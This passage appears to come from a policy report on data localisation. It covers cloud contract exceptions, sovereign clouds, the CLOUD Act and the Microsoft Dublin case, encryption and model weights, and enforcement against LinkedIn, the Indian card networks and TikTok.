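A cloud contract determines which transfers a provider can make without asking the customer. In its customer agreement, AWS promises not to move content out of the regions a customer has chosen, except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding government order. But AWS's separate service terms override the agreement wherever the two conflict, and they contain the clause on improving AI services. A hospital that read only the main agreement would wrongly conclude that its doctors' dictation had to stay in Frankfurt. AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version.

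Microsoft's EU Data Boundary covers only paid services that are generally available, so it does not protect a hospital's data in a free trial or preview of a new feature. Data that a customer gives to Microsoft's consultants goes to data centres in the United States. Microsoft also does not limit where a customer's own staff may open or move data, so a doctor can read the register on holiday in Thailand, and thereby take it across a border, without Microsoft breaching its commitments.

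Lists of subprocessors matter because each company listed may have staff and computers in other countries. Sometimes a provider hands data over entirely. Under 2024 terms for a service based on VMware's software, for example, Microsoft may pass the details of a difficult support case to VMware if the customer consents. VMware then handles those details as an independent company, under its own terms instead of Microsoft's.

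GDPR accepts standard contractual clauses as a safeguard for transfers. These are fixed terms, approved by the European Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. They make the transfer lawful, but the data still crosses the border. They bind only the companies that sign them, not the recipient's government, so the exporter must also assess the destination country's law. AWS publishes its list of services that move data, partly to help customers with that assessment.

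The clauses would be useless under an exclusive-storage rule, since two companies cannot agree between themselves to set a law aside.

### A second copy abroad

A company under a local-copy rule doesn't need an exception to send a complete copy to its headquarters abroad. An AWS customer can do this by choosing two regions, and the customer agreement treats that choice as consent to the transfer. Local supervisors still get everything they need, but the rule doesn't protect the data from foreign governments.

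Under an exclusive-storage rule, deliberately making the same copy would be evasion in the ordinary sense. But the technical step is identical, and an inspector who looks only at the local data centre will find a complete database whether or not there is another copy in Virginia.

### Locally operated and sovereign clouds

Some governments and providers have tried to close these routes by changing who runs the cloud. In China, local companies operate foreign firms' clouds. Customers of AWS's Ningxia region sign their contract with Western Cloud Data, a Chinese company. Since 2018, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government has operated iCloud for users in mainland China, and Apple has moved the encryption keys for their accounts to China.

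This arrangement puts the data, its operator and the encryption keys under one government, which suits a state that wants access to the data. It doesn't protect users from that state, and Apple's customers were arguably better protected when their keys were in the United States.

Europe's sovereign clouds, by contrast, aim to keep foreigners out. EU residents located in the EU run AWS's European Sovereign Cloud and control its technical support and access to its data centres. AWS is gradually moving to staff it only with EU citizens. The cloud also has its own security operations centre, which should reduce the need to pool logs abroad.

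Amazon designed this cloud to keep running indefinitely even if it loses contact with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorised staff in the EU can get independent access to a replica of the source code they need to maintain it. This provision suggests that the software ordinarily comes from the wider company. Engineers in the United States may therefore still influence what the German data centres do by writing updates, without logging in.

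Microsoft has kept more of its global workforce involved. It launched its Sovereign Cloud in June 2025, and *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the controls Microsoft added in October 2026. Under one control, Data Guardian, a European partner oversees Microsoft engineers' remote logins to customers' live systems. Another keeps a record of this access that nobody can alter without detection. Customers can also hold the master key to their data on their own hardware.

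Europe's Data Guardian closely resembles digital escorting. In both, a trusted local person watches a foreign engineer at work, and the protection depends on how well that person understands what they see. Data Guardian has the advantage that Microsoft has announced it publicly. Investigators can also check its access record later, though they can't recover data that an engineer has already read.

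Microsoft also sells versions of its cloud and AI tools that run on a customer's own hardware, in some cases fully offline. The table compares these arrangements on each of the five routes.

| Route | Locally operated cloud in China | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft cloud with Data Guardian | Offline on the customer's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from abroad | A Chinese company operates the service | EU residents in the EU run daily operations | Foreign engineers can log in under European oversight | Closed while offline |
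| Names, settings and logs | AWS's Chinese regions are separate from its global ones | Settings, permissions and billing data can stay in the EU | Data Guardian doesn't affect them | Closed while offline |
| Copies and services in other regions | AWS's copying feature doesn't work across the divide | Separate from other regions, with tighter limits on moving data | Depends on the services and settings chosen | Closed while offline |
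| Contract exceptions | The Chinese operator's terms apply | An addendum adds restrictions | Exceptions for previews, subprocessors and others can still apply | Matter little while nothing leaves |
| Second copy abroad | The customer can still export one | The customer can still export one | The customer can still export one | The customer can still carry one out |

None of these arrangements stops a customer from making its own copy abroad, and few customers would buy a cloud service that did. A government that wants to prevent such copies therefore has to regulate the customer as well as the provider.

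The stricter arrangements are also less convenient. AWS's sovereign cloud opened with a single region and just over 90 services, and Amazon expects its ordinary regions to be enough for most European customers. Offline systems need staff on site to run and repair them. They also need the model's weights on the customer's own machines, so a developer that keeps its weights private must either trust the customer with a copy or withhold the model.

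## Legal control over data stored in another country

Even if the Frankfurt hospital keeps every copy of its register in Germany and only people in Germany maintain the servers, an American court might still obtain the register. Courts usually get files by ordering a person or company under their jurisdiction to produce them, and they punish those who refuse. In American law, the usual test is whether the person or company has "possession, custody, or control" of the file, wherever it is stored.

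### The emails in Dublin

American judges developed this test in cases about paper records. In the early 1980s, a grand jury investigating drug trafficking served a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank argued that foreign law forbade it to produce them. An appeals court weighed the American interest against the foreign one and ruled against the bank.

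Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire distinguish two kinds of control in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (2020). A company has legal control if it has a right to the file, and day-to-day control if its staff can access it in practice. They read the cases as showing that complete control of either kind is probably enough for a court to order the company to produce the file. Courts also demand more from a party to the case than from an outsider, because a party has a motive to hide evidence.

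In December 2013 a magistrate in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer suspected of drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account information it had in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were stored in Dublin. Microsoft chose the data centre based on the country a customer gave when signing up, and did not check whether this was accurate. Its staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

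Two judges sided with the government, reasoning that Microsoft would do the searching instead of the police, so the warrant worked like a subpoena and reached whatever Microsoft controlled. The Second Circuit reversed them in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), relying on the presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Congress gave no such indication in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which authorised the warrant, and warrants traditionally allow searches of particular places in the United States. The court also distinguished Microsoft from the bank, because a bank's records of its customers' accounts are its own business papers, whereas Microsoft was only a caretaker of its customer's emails. The court had never upheld a subpoena that made a caretaker bring in from abroad what it held for someone else.

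Lynch (2016), one of the three judges, accepted the outcome in a separate opinion but called the statute badly outdated and urged Congress to revise it. He doubted that a provider's choice of server should decide what data the government can obtain. The full Second Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case, over several dissents.

### What the CLOUD Act changed

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March and the justices declared the dispute moot without deciding it. Under the Act's main provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, a provider must disclose communications and customer records in its possession, custody or control, whether they are inside or outside the United States. The provision is specifically about companies that hold other people's data, so it settled the caretaker argument as well as the one about location.

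Lawyers disagree about how much the US CLOUD Act changed. Hemmings and colleagues conclude that Congress mainly confirmed what courts had long held. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by the law firm CMS, describes the Act as extending existing powers to data abroad. The change is small compared with the bank cases but large compared with the 2016 ruling.

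The hospital needs to know when an American parent company controls files held by its German subsidiary, but the Act doesn't define control. CMS expects any local company with an American parent to be subject to the Act. A provider can weaken the argument that the parent has day-to-day control by locking the parent's staff out of the subsidiary's systems, as AWS has largely done with its European cloud. That may not help if the parent still has a legal right to demand the files.

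The government cannot use the Act to collect data in bulk. Prosecutors normally need a warrant to get the content of messages, and a judge must first find probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. The statute allows weaker orders for messages more than 180 days old, but the Justice Department has sought warrants for those too since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the constitution requires them. According to CMS, prosecutors who want data from abroad also need approval from the department's international office.

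A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order. It can use the Act's own procedure if it reasonably believes that the target is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain has had such an agreement since October 2022. The EU has none, so a provider contesting an order for the hospital's data would have to rely on comity, the older doctrine under which courts weigh another country's interests, as in the bank case. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has had to test this in court.

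A provider that obeys an American warrant for personal data stored in the EU might well breach GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. The European Commission pointed this out to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, but it also listed exceptions, including transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest. European law counts the fight against serious crime as such an interest, so obeying a warrant would not always breach GDPR, though a provider could hardly be certain in advance.

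Other countries also order companies to produce data stored abroad. Belgian courts have done so with Yahoo and Skype. In September 2025 an Ontario judge ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French provider, to give police account data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The subsidiary had argued that it had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law, and OVHcloud has applied for judicial review. Since August 2026 the EU's e-evidence rules have let authorities in one member state order a provider elsewhere in the EU to produce data, wherever it is stored. The law firm CMS expects the US CLOUD Act to reach European companies that sell to customers in the United States, so using a European provider may not fully protect data from American orders.

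### Whether data needs its own rules

The Microsoft case contributed to a debate among law professors about whether data is special. *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (Daskal, 2015) argues that data is special because of how it moves and is stored. A file can cross several borders in a second or be split between countries, and an algorithm may move it without its owner knowing. Most people don't know where their email is stored, whereas someone who ships a box of papers to Dublin has chosen where it goes. Daskal concludes that the location of data is a poor basis for deciding whose law applies.

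*Against Data Exceptionalism* (Woods, 2016) argues that data is stored on physical disks in particular countries, and that courts have long dealt with property that moves easily or has no physical form, such as money and debts. It says that several governments may have a legitimate claim to the same file, and that judges can manage the overlap through comity, the practice of respecting other countries' laws and interests.

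Daskal and Woods agree more than their titles suggest, since neither would let a server's location settle a case. They disagree about whether the old doctrines are good enough. Daskal is more convincing about the emails in Dublin, which were stored there because of a country code, and Woods about the weights of a frontier model, because the developer at least chose where to keep its most valuable file.

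### The European objection

Europeans worry about American intelligence agencies obtaining their data, as well as about criminal warrants. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets these agencies make providers hand over foreigners' communications without an individual warrant. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook sending his data from Ireland to the United States. In the 2020 judgment known as Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. The court therefore struck down Privacy Shield, which thousands of companies relied on to send data to the United States, but left standard contractual clauses in place.

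A replacement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it in the EU's General Court, lost in September 2025, and appealed.

Schrems II concerned data sent to America, but in June 2025 French senators asked about data that stays in France. They asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that American authorities would never receive French citizens' data without French consent. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft would comply if compelled, though it said that no European company or public body had been affected so far. The legal position was not new, but providers seldom state it so plainly.

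The French Senate report *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* condemns the state's choice of Microsoft to host the national health-data platform. Documents the senators obtained suggest that a French host met the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The senators wanted the platform moved to a host immune to foreign laws, as French law already required.

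EU law is milder, and as of late 2026 no EU law in force bars American-owned clouds in general. Member states adopted a non-binding declaration on digital sovereignty in November 2025, which welcomes collaboration with partners elsewhere. The regulation on the European Health Data Space requires certain bodies to store and process health data in the EU for some purposes, a requirement that an American company's data centre in Frankfurt could satisfy. Work on an EU-wide security certificate for clouds stalled for years because governments disagreed over whether to require immunity from foreign law. France's own certificate requires it, so American providers license their technology to French-controlled companies instead.

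### How often providers hand data over

Providers reply that American orders are narrow and rare. CMS cites their transparency reports, which show that in the second half of 2024 Microsoft received 173 law-enforcement requests worldwide for business cloud customers' data. Microsoft gave American authorities content from five non-American business customers whose data was stored outside the United States. None of those customers was based in the EU or EFTA. AWS reports that since 2020 it has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the country.

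In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and AWS gave sworn evidence to a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Latombe, who had challenged the data agreement. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public administrations and had one case involving a private company in three years. The deputies asked several times whether the companies would have to obey an American order once all appeals had failed. Microsoft never answered yes or no, and AWS called the question hypothetical. Google's representative said it cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Cyrielle Chatelain, who led much of the questioning, took Microsoft's and AWS's evasions as a yes.

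Latombe doubted that anyone could publish exact counts when some orders are secret. AWS said its figures cover requests of every kind, but Google said American law lets it report intelligence requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. The published figures are good evidence that prosecutors rarely use the CLOUD Act against European businesses, but much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. The number of past orders also doesn't limit what a future American government could demand.

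### Holding the key instead of the disk

A customer who wants to keep data secret may do better to control the encryption key than to insist on where the data is stored, because a provider cannot hand over readable data if it cannot decrypt it. CMS notes that the CLOUD Act gives the US government no power to make providers decrypt data. Microsoft told the French deputies that it cannot supply a customer's data when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault.

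The protection a "customer-held" encryption key gives depends largely on where the key is kept. Some services let a customer create a key and load it into the provider's key system, where the provider's machines use it until the customer withdraws it. A key that never leaves the customer's equipment gives more protection. Even then, encrypting content usually leaves names and logs exposed, and a court with power over the customer can order the customer to decrypt the content.

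American export rules already let encryption stand in for location, up to a point. Under regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, sending, taking or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions. They are in 15 CFR 734.18(a)(5), here in the text current in April 2026:

- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption secures it. It must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, or between the security boundaries that each has in its own country, and no third party may receive the means to decrypt it. Sender and recipient can be the same person.
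- The encryption meets the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, backed by key management that follows current federal guidance, or is at least equally effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a country in group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Data passing through on the internet doesn't count as stored.

An American engineer could therefore keep controlled chip designs on a server in France without a licence, as long as she alone had the key. A French technician's access to the encrypted file would not count as an export. But if she gave the technician the key, knowing that this would release the designs, she would need the same authorisation as she would to send the designs themselves.

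The last condition suggests that the American government doesn't fully trust encryption. Someone who copies an encrypted file can keep it for years in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption, so BIS still forbids deliberately storing such files in the countries it is most worried about.

### Weights in use

As with a working database, encryption protects a model much less while it is in use. Chips produce each word of an answer by multiplying long lists of numbers by the model's weights, so the weights normally have to be readable in the chips' memory while the model runs. Anyone who controls those machines can try to copy the weights. The export provision doesn't help here because it covers sending, taking and storing, but not running.

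Confidential computing narrows this gap. A chip with this feature sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read with ordinary software. Before it receives any key, the chip performs attestation, producing a signed statement of which program it is running there. The key holder's system releases the key only after verifying both the signature and the program. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The chip can protect customers' prompts in the same way.

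The owner of the weights still has to trust the chip's designer, usually an American company, and the approved program, which could have a bug that leaks the weights. Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on traffic between processor and memory and extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a remote intruder, but much less well against a government that can enter the building.

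### An American model under a French key

Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of its model's weights in a data centre near Paris, and a French company holds the only key to that copy. This looks like a strong form of French sovereignty.

An American court that wanted the weights would probably ignore the copy in Paris, because the developer almost certainly has another in the United States. If it didn't, the CLOUD Act would be a poor fit, since it covers data that providers hold for customers and the weights are the developer's own property. But the Second Circuit accepted in its Microsoft ruling that an ordinary subpoena can reach a company's own records abroad. The developer would have legal control of the file if its contract with the French company let it demand the key. If the French company could refuse, the developer would have a defence, though a judge might be suspicious of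 a contract that seemed written to provide one.

A French court, however, could order the French company to decrypt the weights. The company's ability to do so is why the arrangement fits badly with American export rules. If those rules controlled the weights as technology, as the rule dropped in 2025 would have done, a French company that held the key only for safekeeping would be a third party with the means to decrypt, so the encryption provision would not apply. If the company were the intended recipient, the developer would need authorisation to give it the key. The stored copy would therefore be an export under a French key, but not under an American one.

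The developer and the French company could instead split the key, so that a protected chip could decrypt the weights only with both halves.

| Who has the key | Could a French court get readable weights from this copy? | Does the US encryption provision cover the stored copy? | Who can stop this copy from running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American developer | Only with the developer's help | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | The developer |
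| The French company | Yes, through the French company | Probably not | The French company |
| Each has half | Only with both halves | Arguably, since half a key decrypts nothing | Either |

With a split key, neither side can read this copy without the other, so each can veto its use. France would still need the developer's consent to run the model, so the arrangement would do little for a government that feared an American shutdown of the model.

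Protecting prompts may matter more to French customers than protecting the weights. If a French hospital asked this model to summarise patient records, and the developer could read and store the prompts, American authorities might obtain them with a warrant under the CLOUD Act. The French key to the weights would not protect the prompts. The hospital would need to encrypt them separately, with a key that the developer could not use outside a protected chip.

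## What enforcement of localisation laws has achieved

Regulators usually report fines and blocked websites, which show their effort but not what happened to the data. Enforcement can achieve three different results: a copy of the data is kept in the country, no copy is kept abroad, or people and governments abroad can no longer access the data.

A local-copy rule aims only to have a copy of the data stored in the country, so it can achieve its aim without preventing foreign governments from accessing the data. The evidence is also strongest for local storage, since an inspector can look at a local database but cannot search everywhere for other copies. In the cases below, regulators mostly relied on documents and answers from the companies.

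### Russia's block and its fines

Russia's first big target was LinkedIn, which had more than six million registered members there. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, asked the company where it kept Russians' data, got no satisfactory answer and went to court. A Moscow district court ruled against LinkedIn in August 2016, the city court rejected its appeal on 10 November, and internet providers started blocking the site a week later. The breach was easy to establish because LinkedIn was open about keeping its data centres abroad.

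In March 2017 Roskomnadzor said that LinkedIn had refused to move the data to Russia. The block therefore produced no local copy, and the profiles of the six million Russian members stayed on foreign servers, where American courts could reach them as easily as before. The block made it harder for LinkedIn to collect new data from Russians, but only by cutting off their access to the service.

Roskomnadzor was slower to block larger platforms and fined them instead. The first fines were tiny, because Russian law had no specific penalty for storing data abroad until December 2019.

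| Date | Company | Fine | Approximate value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Facebook and Twitter | 3,000 roubles each, for not saying where they kept the data | $50 each |
| February 2020 | Facebook and Twitter | 4 million roubles each | $63,000 each |
| August 2021 | Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp | 17, 15 and 4 million roubles | $230,000, $200,000 and $54,000 |
| July 2022 | WhatsApp | 18 million roubles | $300,000 |

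Russia fined WhatsApp the maximum for a repeat localisation offence. Its owner, Meta, took in that much revenue in less than a minute and a half. Facebook and Twitter still had not moved their data when Russia blocked both in March 2022. It did so because of the war in Ukraine and their treatment of Russian state media, not because of localisation.

The law may have worked better on companies that never made the news. In 2021 Roskomnadzor said that the Russian offices of about 600 foreign companies had localised their data, including those of Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and PayPal. Many of these companies had staff, shops or bank accounts in Russia, so they had more to lose than LinkedIn. But in July 2022 a Moscow court fined Apple two million roubles for failing to localise. Perhaps Apple had moved only some of its data, or the regulator had accepted its claim to have done more than it had.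 The figure of 600 is a count of companies that satisfied Roskomnadzor at some point, so it is weak evidence that their local copies were complete. It doesn't show whether they also kept copies abroad, which the law allowed at the time.

### India's bans on new customers

The Indian central bank had more success with a narrower penalty. Its 2018 directive on payment data required payment companies to prove compliance. By the end of that year, each company had to submit a report written by an auditor from a government-approved list and approved by the company's board. The bank could therefore find a breach by reading the reports, without searching for servers.

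On 23 April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express and Diners Club from taking on new domestic card customers from 1 May. On 14 July it barred Mastercard in the same way from 22 July, saying the company had not complied with its data localisation rule despite having had ample time and opportunity. Existing cardholders could keep using their cards.

These bans mostly hurt the card networks and had little effect on the public. Banks could issue new cards on a rival network, and some did so at once. RBL Bank, which then issued credit cards only on Mastercard's network, signed an agreement with Visa. Each month under the ban, Mastercard lost customers it might never win back.

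Mastercard said the central bank had asked it for further details in April 2021, and that it had hired the accounting firm Deloitte for an extra audit. It submitted the result on 20 July, two days before the ban began. The bank lifted Diners Club's ban on 9 November 2021, after about six months, Mastercard's on 16 June 2022, after almost eleven months, and American Express's on 24 August 2022, after almost sixteen months. In each case the bank said the company had shown satisfactory compliance.

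This is good evidence that local copies exist, since all three companies changed or proved something and the regulator had independent auditors to check it. It is less certain that the foreign copies are gone. Mastercard said in December 2018 that it had proposed a date for deleting Indian cardholders' data from its servers abroad, but warned that deletion would make payments less secure. An auditor can check deletion only from the foreign databases a company discloses. The bank also never published what each company had done wrong, so an outsider can't tell whether the problem was a missing copy in India or a surviving one elsewhere.

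The directive did little about foreign access, since it lets companies process payments abroad for up to a day.

### TikTok's Chinese engineers and Chinese servers

The most revealing case about hidden copies comes from Ireland, under the GDPR, which doesn't require local storage. The GDPR allowed TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, to keep Europeans' data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could open the data remotely, which counts as a transfer to China.

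The Irish regulator learned of this from TikTok itself during ordinary supervision, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *The TikTok Decision* (2026). It opened an inquiry on 14 September 2021, as the High Court judge Mulcahy (2025) records in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*. TikTok's privacy policy of October 2021 did not name China or tell users that staff there could read their data.

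On 2 May 2025, the Data Protection Commission announced fines of €530 million against TikTok, with €485 million for its data transfers and €45 million for its privacy policy (Data Protection Commission, 2025). If TikTok did not bring its data handling into line with the law within six months, it would have to suspend the transfers.

The regulator found that TikTok had not shown, as required, that data opened in China was protected about as well as it would be in Europe. It did not find that Chinese officials had taken anyone's data. TikTok's own study of Chinese law had identified several laws, including those on anti-terrorism and counter-espionage, that fell well short of European standards. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to remote access, but the regulator found that it had not assessed the question well enough.

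Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it stored no European data on servers in China. It corrected this in April 2025. It had discovered in February that servers in China had held a limited amount of European data, which it said it had since deleted. The regulator had already sent its draft decision to the other European authorities on 21 February. A well-staffed authority had spent more than three years investigating TikTok's transfers to China without finding the copies, and it learned of them only because TikTok checked and reported them.

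TikTok had good reason to admit its false statement, since the regulator would probably have punished it more harshly after discovering the falsehood independently. But another company in the same position might stay silent, and nobody outside it would learn of the case. The Data Protection Commission opened a second inquiry, into the storage of data in China, on 10 July 2025 (*DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers*, 2025).

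Meanwhile TikTok appealed against the first decision. The appeal automatically froze the fines but not the order to suspend transfers, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. TikTok therefore asked for a stay of the order, saying compliance would cost billions of euros, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok wins temporary reprieve on suspension of data transfers* (2025). The High Court granted a temporary stay in June 2025 and a longer one on 13 November. It reasoned that the risk to users was limited and temporary, while TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to calculate. The Supreme Court agreed on 30 April 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

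On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. It held that the regulator could judge whether TikTok's study of Chinese law was adequate without doing its own, which makes such cases much easier for regulators to bring. But it also found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why TikTok's new safeguards, known as Project Clover, did not justify a milder order. The court therefore cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question back to the regulator, according to Arthur Cox.

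The fines are also unsettled. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions about GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice, according to *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. The Court of Justice usually takes more than a year to answer such questions.

Nearly five years after the inquiry began, staff in China could still open Europeans' data. TikTok has built data centres in Dublin and elsewhere in Europe under Project Clover, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, so more of the data is now in Europe. Pressure from regulators and politicians' fears about Chinese spying probably both contributed to that. If TikTok's account is right, the known copies in China are gone. The regulator initially objected only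 to foreign access, and although it has won the legal argument on that point, it has not yet stopped any of the access.

### What the statistics measure

*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether laws of this kind change what companies do in general, which individual cases can't show. It examines where companies built data centres in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024.

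The researchers first had an AI model grade each country's main privacy law from 0, for no rules on transfers, to 6, for requiring official approval of every transfer. A human checked its grades for 20 laws and agreed with all of them. But when the researchers varied the model's instructions, the two most different versions produced different answers in 14% of cases on whether a law was at least as strict as GDPR. By 2024, 71 countries had a law that strict. The researchers then compared the number of new data centres in each country before and after it adopted such a law with the numbers in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did.

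After tightening its law, a country gained an average of about two-thirds of a data centre a year, an increase of 21%, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could easily be zero. In countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers, and so handle a lot of personal data, companies opened about 1.3 more data centres a year, an increase of a third. Richer countries gained about one a year, though the evidence for this is weaker. The number did not change measurably in poorer countries or in those whose industries mostly supply other businesses.

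Governments that pass privacy laws may also try to attract data centres in other ways, such as tax breaks. To check for this, the researchers looked at cryptocurrency mines, which benefit from many of the same incentives but handle no personal data. The laws did not affect the number of mines. Data centre construction in neighbouring countries also did not fall, as it might have if companies had merely moved their projects from there across the border.

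The result for consumer economies is still fragile. The researchers tested six subgroups, which makes it more likely that they would find an effect by chance. After a correction for this, the effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.18). It becomes highly significant (p = 0.001) when the most extreme values are also capped, such as a year in which one country opened 189 data centres. Capping is a normal way to handle such lopsided data, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

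Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose that a law forces a firm to do a share *s* of its computing at home, where computing costs *L* per unit, when it would rather do it all abroad at a lower price *R*. The firm's average price is then

*R* + (*L* − *R*) × *s*

A stricter law raises *s* and therefore the average price, so the firm buys less computing in total. Whether it buys more at home depends on the domestic price, so a poor country where computing is expensive may end up with fewer servers of its own if it copies a rich country's law. In a made-up example, *R* is 1 and total demand is inversely proportional to the square of the average price. If *L* is 1.5 and the law raises the required share from 20% to 40%, the average price rises from 1.1 to 1.2. Total computing falls by 16%, but domestic computing rises by 68%. If *L* is 10, as it might be in a country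 with an unreliable electricity supply, the average price rises from 2.8 to 4.6 and domestic computing falls by 26%.

The study is limited evidence about localisation because most of the 71 countries put conditions on transfers, as the EU does, and do not order companies to store data at home. The grading also excludes rules for single industries, so India gets a 1, among the most permissive grades, despite its payment-data directive.

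The business survey by the OECD and the WTO measures what managers expect localisation to cost. In separate interviews for the same project, cloud companies told Del Giovane and colleagues that localisation also makes it harder to share the technical traces they use to recognise attacks, and that small customers suffer most from higher prices and a poorer choice of services. The companies have an interest in saying so, but their point about attacks is as plausible as the one about payment fraud.

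Neither the study nor the survey would reveal a hidden copy. A company might rent space in a new data centre in Jakarta, keep the required database there and still send a duplicate to Virginia every night. This would look like a success for the law in the data-centre figures, and the company's managers could truthfully complain in the survey about the cost of the Jakarta database without mentioning Virginia. The statistics are therefore evidence only of the first kind of success, and that evidence is indirect because a new data centre shows that there is room for local copies, not that any company keeps its data there.

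### Suspending the rules in wartime

Ukraine suspended its storage rules for government data when keeping the data in the country became more dangerous than moving it abroad. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law barred state bodies from storing data in public clouds, and the government kept it on servers in its own buildings. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before the invasion, and ministries began moving their records to data centres elsewhere in Europe. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre, according to Microsoft, which hosted some of the data.

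Banks followed after the central bank let them, in March, keep customers' data in clouds in the EU, Britain, the United States and Canada. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved four petabytes of data from about 3,500 servers in the country to Amazon's cloud in less than 45 days.

This was a complete and deliberate failure on the second and third measures, because the government wanted copies abroad and accepted that foreign companies would hold them. It could do this partly because the host countries were friendly. A government that distrusts every country with large data centres would have a harder choice.

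The move also came very late. Copying petabytes takes weeks, even with permission, and a government that waits until it is attacked to change the law may lose the data before it can copy it. A rule that data must be stored only at home, with an exception for wartime, therefore protects data much less well than an existing backup abroad, such as Estonia's in Luxembourg.

Suspending a localisation law is also hard to undo. When the war ends, Ukraine can order its ministries and banks to move their data back to the country, and the cloud companies can certify that they have deleted their copies. The government would have to trust those certificates, much as the Irish regulator has to trust TikTok's statement about the servers in China.

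### Which penalties worked

The table applies the three measures to the enforcement cases.

| Case | Does a local copy exist? | Are foreign copies gone? | Has foreign access stopped? | How did the breach come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn in Russia | No | No | No | The regulator asked, and the company gave no satisfactory answer |
| Facebook and Twitter in Russia | No, as of the 2022 blocks | No | No | The companies did not show that they had localised |
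| Card networks in India | Yes, according to the central bank | Partly, as far as audits can show | No, and the directive doesn't require it | Required audits and the bank's follow-up questions |
| TikTok in Ireland | Increasingly, though GDPR doesn't require it | Known copies in China are gone, according to TikTok | No | TikTok disclosed the access, and later the copies |

India's ban on new customers worked best. It cost the card networks money every month, it ended when they complied, and the market was too large for them to leave easily. The central bank could also impose it without much harm to the public, because existing cards kept working and Visa could serve the banks that needed new ones. A regulator with no substitute provider would hurt its own public with such a ban, and might give in before the companies did.

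Russia's fines failed because they were far smaller than the cost of moving the data. Its block on LinkedIn was severe enough, but the company evidently valued the Russian market less than its freedom to choose where to store data. Once the block was in place, Russia had nothing more to threaten it with. TikTok faced a serious fine and order, but its lawyers have so far kept both from taking effect.

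These penalties work on companies that want to do business in the country. They would not deter a thief or a foreign intelligence agency, neither of which has local customers to lose. Even against willing companies, the clear successes are all of the first kind. No inspector, auditor or journalist found a secret foreign copy in any of these cases. TikTok found the only one that came to light, on its servers in China, through its own search. The number of others cannot be estimated from the public record.

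## Whether the location of every copy can be verified

The Irish regulator learned of TikTok's copies in China only because the company reported them. Better technology might not have helped. A customer can use timing measurements and cryptography to check remotely that a copy is in a particular place, but these methods can't show that there is no copy anywhere else.

Remote tests can establish a minimum number of copies of a file but never a maximum. Suppose an inspector sends a server in Frankfurt questions that only someone with the file could answer. A company that secretly keeps another copy in Virginia will give the same answers, at the same speed, as a company with only the Frankfurt copy, because the Virginia copy plays no part in the exchange.

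### Timing a reply

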